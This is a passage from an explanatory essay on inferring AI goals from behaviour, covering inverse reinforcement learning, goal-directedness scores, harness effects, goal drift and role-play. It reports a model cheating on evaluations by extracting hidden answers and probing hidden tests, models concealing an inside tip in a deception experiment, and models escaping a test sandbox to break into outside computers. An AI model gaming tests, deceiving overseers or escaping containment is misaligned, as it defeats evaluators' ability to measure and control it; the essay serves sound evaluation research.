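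For example, suppose a mouse can choose between three doors, which lead to cheddar, brie and nothing. Either cheese would end its hunger, and the mouse always takes the cheddar. A utility function over hunger treats the cheeses alike, so at best it predicts a probability of one half for each, for a score of ln(1/2) − ln(1/3), or 0.41. A utility function over foods can put cheddar first and predict the mouse perfectly, for a score of ln 3, or 1.10. The function over foods scores higher whether the mouse prefers cheddar or only wants to stop being hungry and follows the stronger smell.

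The theorem implies that an agent directed at some outcome next week will usually also look directed at something it can bring about tomorrow, so testers don't need to watch it for a week. But they can't tell from the score which of the two it cares about for its own sake.

### How precisely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard raise the related problem of how to tell how specific a goal is, which they call granularity. A mouse that goes for the cheese may want to eat it now, or only to claim it and eat it later, and it might also settle for cream cheese. More generally, if we describe a goal as a list of statements that the mouse is trying to make true, we need a way to tell whether it is aiming at a list of n statements or at the same list with one more added. For example, a tennis player who wins in under an hour may have wanted just to win, or to win in under an hour.

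MEG's search doesn't solve this problem, and it is biased towards the more detailed goal. The theorem about means and ends applies here too, because a detailed description of an outcome determines any vaguer one. If we know the mouse got cheddar, we know it got cheese. The detailed description can therefore never score lower than the vaguer one.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. They used a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row, a goal region starting in the top right corner, and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent upwards. They made the goal region one, two, three or four squares long and scored the optimal policy for each length. They knew the true goal because they had chosen it.

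| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the region was a single square, the search found a utility function that scored slightly lower than the true goal, because it is not guaranteed to find the best one. For the larger regions, it found goals that scored far higher than the true one. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour more precisely. MacDermott and colleagues explain that success at a narrow goal is harder to achieve by accident, so it is stronger evidence of deliberate optimisation. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the agent was optimising anything, but someone who used the score to find out what it was optimising would have been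 wrong in three cases out of four.

### A maze without cheese

Another example from Rajcic and Søgaard is less damaging. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. No route is better than any other, so every policy is optimal, and wandering is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as directed at anything outside its influence.

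The objection would work against a score that counts optimal moves, which would give the wandering mouse the maximum score, but MEG gives it zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system never has a positive score for a utility function it can't affect. If every policy brings the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it is to move at random, so the prediction is no better than guessing.

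Rajcic and Søgaard know of this proof and grant that it may deal with a similar case, in which a stone replaces the mouse. They add in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in the empty grid. In their view, the result shows only that all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese, not that the mouse isn't after it. They are right that a score of zero doesn't prove the absence of a goal, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A hungry mouse in an empty maze may want cheese badly, but the test can't detect this, and a score of zero is a fair way to express that.

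In a third example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict may depend on how one models the situation. But if utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy has the same expected utility, so MEG is zero by definition, regardless of how one draws the causal diagram. MEG could be positive if utility also depended on how quickly the mouse got there, but that would be a different goal. These examples do little to undermine MEG, but granularity remains a real difficulty.

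### Rewards that make any behaviour optimal

Researchers have studied the ambiguity of goals for much longer in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and a program learns a policy that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and tries to recover the reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that it is large.

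Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the central theorem. A policy is optimal if, in every state, taking a different action once and then returning to the policy would not increase the expected reward. For a known environment, this condition is a list of linear inequalities in the rewards, and any reward function that satisfies all of them fits the behaviour perfectly.

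A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy in every environment, because no action is better than another and whatever the agent does is optimal. More observations therefore can't exclude this explanation. As a heuristic, Ng and Russell choose, from the rewards that fit, one for which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward but provides no further evidence about the agent.

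MEG excludes the zero reward differently. It predicts that an indifferent agent chooses at random, so consistent behaviour is evidence against indifference. This inference is plausible for a mouse but more doubtful for a language model, which may give the same answer every time out of habit even if it is indifferent between two answers.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change what the agent would do in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore express the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, on a different scale.

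Reward functions that differ by more than their units can also produce the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a result that holds even when the observer knows the exact probability of every action. Suppose each square of a maze has an arbitrary value Φ. Whenever the mouse moves, its reward falls by the value of the square it leaves and rises by γ times the value of the square it enters, where γ is the factor by which it discounts each later step. After discounting, each rise cancels the next fall, so over a long path only the fall for the starting square remains, and the mouse can't avoid that. These changes to the reward don't affect its behaviour, however large they are. A mouse that cares only about the cheese therefore acts exactly like one that also likes entering certain squares and equally dislikes leaving them.

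The same ambiguity arises when researchers use these methods to try to reconstruct the reward function implicit in language models trained on human preferences. According to *Learning from Failures* (2025), infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The paper proposes to reduce the ambiguity by giving special weight to cases that an initial reconstruction gets wrong.

### Separating what a system wants from how it plans

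The results so far assume that the agent acts optimally or makes mistakes in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide the explanation of a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skills, biases and blunders. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

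The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that behaviour can't rule out any reward function without some assumption about the planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. This is because, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

Suppose a model in the block test measures each block once and builds a poor tower. Each of the following combinations produces the same transcript.

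| What the model wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| A tall tower | Carelessly |
| A low tower | Carelessly, and it mistakes rewards for penalties |
| Nothing | It follows fixed habits |
| To make exactly the moves it made | Perfectly, one move at a time |
| Not to make the moves it made | It always picks the worst option |

Suppose a language model builds a tall tower in a test. One explanation is that it wants a tall tower and plans carefully. Another is that it wants to make exactly the moves it made, a trivial goal that would fit any behaviour and that appears when testers score a model against its own text. A third is that it wants a low tower but chooses moves that work against that goal. This explanation is more troubling because it reverses both parts of the first and still fits the same behaviour. Any reasonable account of an agent can be reversed in this way.

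Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann use a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. If a program outputs a planner and a reward function, a few more instructions can apply the planner to the reward to get the policy. A few more can turn the policy into an explanation in which the agent wants nothing and follows fixed habits, or one in which it wants exactly what it does. These degenerate explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so the explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the original.

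Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They support this with examples from human psychology. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to specify many such details. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, so an account of a person's biases contains information about its writer as well as about the person's behaviour.

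The conjecture is less convincing for systems much simpler than people. For a chess program, "it tries to win and searches eight moves ahead" may well be the shortest description of the behaviour. But it would be only a few instructions shorter than the degenerate alternatives, and the difference depends on the programming language, so simplicity is a weak basis for deciding what goal a system has.

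Observers can avoid this result by making assumptions about the planner, as everyone does in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think people must share them, since people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. The participants who watched the agent get stuck on its way to the red gem presumably relied on such assumptions. They had good reason to expect human-like mistakes in that experiment, but it is less clear what mistakes to expect from a language model.

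Wrong assumptions about an agent's mistakes can distort a score considerably. MEG models agents as making minor mistakes often and serious ones rarely. In another test on the cliff grid, MacDermott and colleagues scored policies that mostly made the best move but departed from it at a fixed rate. At a rate of 0.1, the reward in the environment, which the policies mostly served, scored only 2.4, while the best utility function found by search fitted the behaviour much better and scored 26.1. A likely reason is that these policies step off the cliff as readily as they make any other mistake, whereas MEG models an agent that wants to avoid the cliff as rarely stepping off it.

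The method of Everitt and colleagues also depends on a normative assumption, namely that the model was trying to do the subtasks well.

### Narrowing the list of goals

Deciding in advance which goals to consider can reduce the ambiguity. MacDermott and colleagues do this by leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables. The mouse can then score highly for getting cheese or avoiding it, but not for making the exact moves it makes.

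The right variables depend on the system. Suppose a model is asked for a tall tower half the time and a low one the other half, and it always complies. If the tower's height is the only target variable, the best available prediction is an even chance of either, and the score is zero. If the height and the request are both target variables, a utility function that rewards matching them predicts every choice, and the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction for agents that are given one. But testers have to suspect a goal before they can include its variables, so this approach does little to reveal goals that nobody has thought of.

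Another approach is to give each candidate goal a prior probability and update it on the evidence. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) do this in *Agents and Devices* for a more basic question, whether a system is better described as pursuing a goal or as reacting mechanically to its inputs. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. A mechanical description of the neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short, even though the network only reacts to the current position.

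In the experiments, an object moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis is that the object wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a best move with a fixed but unknown probability. The device hypothesis is that its next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, and the calculation compares how probable each makes the observed path. In the results below, a lower number means a better fit, and each extra point means the path is about 2.7 times less probable under that hypothesis.

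| Path | Misfit as a device | Misfit as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The differences are decisive in most cases. For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent are more than 900 to 1. The method is limited to two hypotheses, so it gives a 92% probability that the object on the random path is a device, even though neither hypothesis fits that path well.

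Whether a path counts as evidence of agency also depends on which kinds of agent Orseau and colleagues include in their hypotheses. On one path, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent with a single fixed goal fitted this path much worse than a device, with a misfit of 92.1 compared with 64.5. When they allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent's misfit fell to 30.3. This change in the hypotheses turned the same path from strong evidence against agency into strong evidence for it.

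Adding a prior doesn't help behaviour distinguish between goals that call for the same moves. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two goals only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Suppose we weight goals by description length, as Orseau and colleagues suggest for the general case, and "any cheese" is two bits shorter than "this piece of cheese". "Any cheese" then starts out four times as probable. After a thousand runs with one piece of cheese in the maze, it will still be four times as probable, and that preference comes entirely from the prior.

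### Changing the environment

A tester can distinguish such goals only in a situation where they lead to different moves. Amin and Singh describe an agent that takes the shortest path to a square x from anywhere in a maze. It may care only about x, or it may also value another square, y, somewhat less, with the walls placed so that this doesn't affect its path. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y if that takes at most 4 steps and x is at least 11 steps away. This shows that it values y and gives some idea of how much.

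They prove that an experimenter with full control over the environment can recover the reward of every state to any desired precision, apart from the choice of units. The experimenter first sorts the states into pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other takes it to the partner state, so its choice reveals which of the two it prefers. The experimenter repeats this with the winners to find the best state, and with the losers to find the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds of each gamble until the agent is indifferent, which reveals how much that state is worth.

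A single experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of about one hundredth, around 20 experiments are enough.

Amin and Singh admit that nobody is likely to have this much control over an agent's environment. They also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points. They developed a method for choosing a series of mazes that rules out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

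Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that an observer can identify the reward pursued by an agent that makes random errors by watching it in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that, if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states, the inferred reward will carry over to a new environment even when other rewards also fit the behaviour. Predicting an agent's behaviour may therefore require less evidence than identifying its goal.

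All of these proofs make demanding assumptions about the agent. Amin and Singh assume that it acts optimally in every environment. If it makes systematic mistakes, the problem of the unknown planner returns, and Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily solve it. Arghal and colleagues list several requirements for identifying a goal from behaviour, including that the agent generalises perfectly to new environments and that the observer can design those environments. They consider these requirements unlikely to hold for language model agents. They also cite a proof that an agent's mistaken beliefs about its environment limit what others can learn about its goals. For example, a mouse that goes left because it wrongly believes the cheese is there looks just like one that wants to avoid cheese.

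The agent must also keep the same reward function from one environment to the next. This assumption is reasonable for a mouse whose maze gets a new wall. But a language model learns about its environment from its prompt, which may also contain its goal, so a tester who rewrites the prompt to describe a new situation may change the goal too. If that happens, the tester can't combine the results into evidence about a single goal.

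Varying the tests can still rule out particular hypotheses. If a model builds the lowest tower when asked to, its goal isn't simply to build tall towers regardless of the request. Its goal may be to follow instructions, or to produce the sort of transcript that earned approval in training. To distinguish between the two, a tester would need a request for which these goals would lead to different actions, such as a request for an honest but unwelcome assessment of the user's work. A model that gave the assessment would have passed up easy approval. But developers may also have rewarded honest criticism in training, so the tester would need to know a good deal about the training before drawing a conclusion.

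## How prompts, scaffolding and scoring rules change the result

A score depends on the elicitation method, the scaffold and the rule for counting successes. For example, testers who rewrite a prompt to distinguish between two possible goals may also change how well the model performs the task.

Two results from 2026 show how much the choice of prompt, scaffolding and scoring rule can change a score. Both concern performance rather than goal-directedness, but researchers compute goal-directedness scores from the same kind of test runs, so those scores depend on the same choices.

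### The same model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and how to win by experimenting. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model selects what to record in its notes and carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

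| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Someone who saw only the Standard results would conclude that Astra's score depends heavily on how much it reasons, although oddly it did better with no reasoning than with a little. Someone who saw only the other column would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters. (Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for a difference to show.)

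ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. Comparing numbers from different columns causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Sol's score also depended on the harness, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction.

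A harness could distort a goal-directedness score in the same way. Suppose researchers applied the formula of Everitt and colleagues to these games, and predicted from short subtasks that full effort would return 100% and random play 0%. Astra would then score 0.63 with one harness and 1.00 with the other. The lower score would look like a lack of effort, but it would more likely be due to Astra having to rely on its notes.

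### Counting a cheat as a failure or a success

The rule for counting successes can change a model's score even when its runs stay the same. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. The software tasks number over 100 and take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

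Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to score it. The estimate depended mostly on how the evaluators treated these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
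|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. The evaluators instead relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

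How a scoring rule treats cheating determines which goal the model is scored on. If cheating counts as failure, the goal is to solve the task within the rules, and if it counts as success, the goal is to pass the tests by any means. A run in which the model extracts the expected answer is poor evidence that it was pursuing the first goal but good evidence that it was pursuing the second, so the same transcripts could earn a low or a high score for goal-directedness depending on the rule.

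METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. If different wording had stopped Sol from cheating, all three scoring rules would have produced the same score.

### Sampling an answer the model considers unlikely

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested how sampling affects the evidence. Shkolnikov gave two downloadable models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a log of equipment events and asked them yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings.

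Sampling sometimes produced a false answer even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. Common sampling methods discard very unlikely options, so a false answer was possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled replies was false. A tester who counts false replies is therefore partly measuring the sampling method. Repeating the test many times shows how often that method produces false replies, but another method may produce them at a different rate.

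### What a model can do and what it tends to do

This dependence matters more for some claims than for others. To show that a model can do something, testers need only one elicitation method that works, provided that the success isn't due to luck or the scaffold. Astra's 99.9% shows that it can win nearly all the games when it has access to its earlier reasoning. The 62.7% doesn't count against this, because a model that fails under one set of conditions may still succeed under another.

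The condition about the scaffold can be hard to apply. In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and planners for particular games. ARC Prize advises readers to treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such tools.

To show that a model tends to do something, testers need to specify the situations in which it is supposed to do it and how common each one is. For example, suppose a model has to measure blocks for users who ask in different ways, and we record how often it measures each block more than once.

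| Kind of request | Share of runs with repeated measurements | Share of requests in mix A | Share of requests in mix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for accuracy | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Gives no hint either way | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Says the user is in a hurry | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| **Average for the model** | | **77%** | **42%** |

The model behaves the same way in both mixes, but it looks diligent in one and careless in the other. A second model that repeated its measurements in 60% of runs, whatever the request, would rank below the first model in mix A and above it in mix B. More runs would make each average more precise but would not establish which mix is right.

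Most tests don't justify their mix of situations. For example, Everitt and colleagues average their scores over equal numbers of runs with three, four and five blocks. The design is sensible, but nobody claims that real tasks come in those proportions. A firm that knows what its customers ask for could choose a matching mix and get a meaningful average for its own product. Without that knowledge, it is better to report results for each kind of situation separately. In the earlier example, the useful finding is that the first model cuts corners when users are in a hurry, which neither average shows.

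### How agents drift from an assigned goal

Task length is one condition that short tests leave out. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied whether agents gradually depart from their original goal. They had four models from 2024 manage an investment portfolio in a simulated stock market. The system prompt told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and each stock suited one goal but not the other.

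The researchers compared the share of its budget that a model spent on the right stocks with the share in an undisturbed baseline run. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. They repeated each condition with 20 random seeds.

In the first experiment, the model spent 30 simulated quarters receiving news reports and emails that favoured the opposite goal. A pension fund might write that it needed better returns, for instance, but no message directly told the model to change its goal. When the system prompt only stated the goal, final drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models with the goal of maximising profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models with the goal of minimising emissions. When the prompt added that this was the model's one and only goal, drift fell significantly in every case.

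In the second experiment, the model had to pursue the opposite goal first. For example, it might have to make profits until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, or about 3,000 to 91,000 tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes). The researchers then scored the next 10 quarters.

Drift increased with the length of the first phase, but by very different amounts across models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had a positive score for its purchases in 240 runs. Its only notable lapse came after the longest first phase, with hostile messages added, when it failed to sell many of the high-emission stocks it already held.

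Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked at opposite ends for goal drift in these two experiments. With the plain prompt and the profit goal, it and GPT-4o drifted the most, with scores above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. In the second experiment, which always used the emphatic prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted the least.

### Evidence that agents copy their earlier behaviour

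Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift after a change of goal, including that the system prompt gets too far away as the conversation grows. To test this, they replaced the whole first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for almost every model, so distance alone can't explain it.

When the researchers erased the conversation before the second phase but left the portfolio as it was, drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase. This is evidence against the explanation that drift increased because a larger portfolio is harder to manage. Together with the previous result, it suggests that the increase came from the record of the model's earlier actions.

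Arike and colleagues favour pattern-matching as the explanation, meaning that a model continues the pattern of behaviour it finds in the conversation. To test this, they replaced all the model's earlier replies with meaningless strings of characters. Drift scores rose with the number of these strings in the conversation, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be most affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

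The test with meaningless replies also shows a limitation of the drift score. A model that copies nonsense stops using its trading tools and gets the maximum score, even though it hasn't adopted the opposite goal. A high score can therefore mean either that a model has switched goals or that it has stopped pursuing any goal.

The models' accounts provide some evidence of a switch. At the end of each run in the second experiment, the researchers asked the model what goal it was following. The models that drifted most were also the most likely to name a goal other than the assigned one, usually a mixture of both. But each model could see its trades when it answered and may have inferred a goal from them, as an observer would. Its answer is therefore not independent evidence of what guided the trades.

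### Newer models and inherited drift

Newer models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used a stronger prompt and a different score, based on the model's current holdings, so the score could return to zero after a lapse. All the newer models scored at or near zero for 30 quarters.

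The results changed when the newer models took over from a weaker one. Each received the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and continued it for 10 quarters. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Models with a reasoning mode resisted more, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All the models continued the same transcript, so it is unclear how typical these results are.

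Some of this apparent drift was probably confusion about the instructions. Several models named the right goal but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. When the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included those stocks, GPT-5-mini went from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently, but most other models improved little or not at all.

In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt halfway through. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A tendency to continue whatever the transcript shows would explain why Qwen3-235B kept the old goal here and why it abandoned its assigned goal when it inherited another model's trades. Commitment to the original goal would explain only the first result.

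The effect also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while under pressure to treat the sickest first. After taking over a run in which GPT-4o mini had faced this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues think the main reason the other models didn't is that the task was simpler, but shorter runs or the models' preferences between the two goals might also explain the result.

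### Whether the goal belongs to the prompt or the model

All of these experiments measure the pursuit of an assigned goal, which doesn't show that the goal is the model's own. Shkolnikov explains why in a discussion of deception, and the argument applies equally to other behaviour:

1. A model's reply depends on its training and its input. Random sampling affects which reply comes out but doesn't supply an objective.
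2. In many experiments, the input contains an objective, such as protecting the profits from a trade.
3. This objective, together with what the model learned in training about how people pursue such objectives, is enough to explain the behaviour.
4. The behaviour is therefore no evidence that the model also has an objective of its own.

Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the audience without having thought of the deception or wanted it. In the same way, a model's deceptive behaviour may come from the objective in its prompt. The model may still have an objective of its own, but an experiment can't detect it if the prompted objective would produce the same behaviour.

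Shkolnikov also tested how much of a deceptive strategy comes from the prompt. Gemma and Qwen played an automated trader that had acted on an inside tip and then had to answer a manager's questions about the trade. Shkolnikov used the probabilities of the two answers to measure how strongly each model preferred concealing the tip to admitting it. Some prompts gave the trader a motive for concealment by saying that admitting the tip would forfeit the profits. Others also supplied a tactic, which was to attribute the trade to public analysis. Adding the tactic increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The motive alone had much less effect than the two together, although the models could presumably have worked out the tactic from the motive.

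A model may not pursue an objective stated in its prompt. In another experiment, the prompt told the trader to maximise quarterly returns. If the model were pursuing that aim, the instruction should make it conceal more when concealment preserved profits and less when concealment forfeited them. With positively worded questions, the instruction increased concealment in both cases. For Gemma, the increase was 12 points when concealment preserved profits and 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because checks suggested that the models hadn't properly registered what concealment would gain or lose. Concealment may have increased in both cases because the instruction led the models to portray a ruthless trader rather than calculate how to make money.

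Shkolnikov's argument goes too far in counting objectives that come from training, as well as those in the prompt, as externally supplied. Everything in a model comes from its training or its input, so by that standard it is hard to see how any behaviour could show that a model has its own objective. People also get many of their goals from their upbringing, and we still consider those goals theirs. Shkolnikov cites Davidson's causal view of reasons, but that view doesn't require a reason to originate in the agent. A driver who signals because an instructor taught him to still signals for a reason. The argument is much stronger against treating a goal in the prompt as intrinsic, because that goal disappears when the prompt changes.

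### Language models as role-players

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a general account of why a model's apparent goals change with its prompt. A chatbot's prompt typically sets a scene and describes a character, such as a helpful assistant. The model then produces the text that would plausibly come next, which amounts to playing that character. The character changes as the conversation adds to the description or overrides it.

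"Role play with large language models" distinguishes the simulator, which is the model together with the software that samples from it, from the characters it simulates. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own. If a user coaxes a chatbot into making threats, this shows only that the model can play hostile characters as well as polite ones, not that a hostile entity is hidden behind the polite character.

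In a game of 20 questions, a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A model told to do the same can give consistent answers without having chosen an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a model likewise keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one.

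Shkolnikov found much the same with Gemma and Qwen. When the models were told to choose secretly from ten options, their later answers were spread across all ten. But when the text already contained a choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and if they had named an option earlier in the conversation, they stuck with it about 99% of the time. Commitments were therefore quite stable once written down, which matters for agents that keep notes or hidden reasoning. A player like Astra can record a plan and return to it many moves later, though how much it can record depends on the harness.

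The role-play view fits goal drift well. A model that takes over from a drifting portfolio manager has a long description of a manager who drifts, and it continues in that role. The view fits less well with GPT-5.1, which consistently returned to the assigned goal. Its training may have taught it to prioritise the system prompt over the rest of the conversation, which would be a lasting feature of the model, whatever part it plays.

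Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to make them helpful or safe. The models people use today have had a great deal of further training, which may give them a fairly stable character, so the claim that there is nothing behind the roles is less secure for them. The role-play view doesn't settle whether a trained character has goals or only a consistent style.

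### Why dependence on context may not rule out goals

Variation with context doesn't by itself show that a system has no goals, because people's behaviour depends on context too. An accountant may be meticulous at work, where she pursues her employer's goals, and never check a restaurant bill. Everitt and colleagues point out that humans and animals always weigh an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy.

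But the accountant's other goals help explain the variation. She wants to keep her job and doesn't much care about small overcharges, so we can predict where she will be careful. To defend a model in the same way, we would need a fixed set of goals that predicts how its behaviour varies. Such a set is hard to find for a model that switches from profits to emissions because the previous manager did.

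A second reply is that stability across prompts is itself evidence, as Everitt and colleagues argue from the consistent ranking of their models. But what this stability shows depends on what the testers varied. GPT-5.1 kept to the goal in the system prompt despite hostile messages, another model's drift and a user who asked for the opposite. It switched goals when the researchers changed the system prompt. Its stable disposition was therefore to follow the system prompt, not to favour profits or lower emissions.

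Testers would have to assign opposite goals and look for a bias that remains to find a preference of that kind. The first experiment by Arike and colleagues comes close, because models drifted more from profits towards lower emissions than the other way round. The researchers say the cause is unclear. The models might have an intrinsic preference for protecting the environment, or the environmental messages might have been more persuasive. The researchers found no simple, objective way to measure how much pressure a message exerts.

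Finally, the goal may belong to the whole system rather than to the model. The prompt and notes can preserve a goal for much longer than a single reply, and the scaffold keeps the model working on it. On this view, the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is a score for Astra with its memory features, and a drift score is for a trading agent with a particular system prompt. Attributing the goal to the system is often more useful, because people deploy systems rather than bare models.

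In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into outside computers. The test prompt supplied the objective, and the software around the models kept them working on it. Shkolnikov separates the agency of the model from that of the system, and considers the incident strong evidence of capability and of a risk to control, but not of malicious agency in the models. Shanahan and colleagues likewise concede that once role-play can affect the world through tools such as email, the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does starts to look "a little moot".

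Attributing a goal to the whole system, rather than to the model alone, limits the evidence to that system. If testers find that a trading agent reliably pursues profits, they have learned about that model with that prompt, memory and set of tools. The same model in another scaffold is a different system, so its goals need testing again.

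## Goals and choices that do not show under test conditions

A system may behave differently in use than it did in the tests, even if the prompt, scaffold and scoring rule stay fixed, because it may meet situations that no test contained. The system may have a goal that the testers never measured. It may pursue a goal that calls for the same actions as the assigned one in every test but different actions elsewhere. Even testers who know its goal exactly may mispredict its choices if they don't know what it believes about the world. All of these problems get harder if the system can recognise a test.

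### Goals that the test never measured
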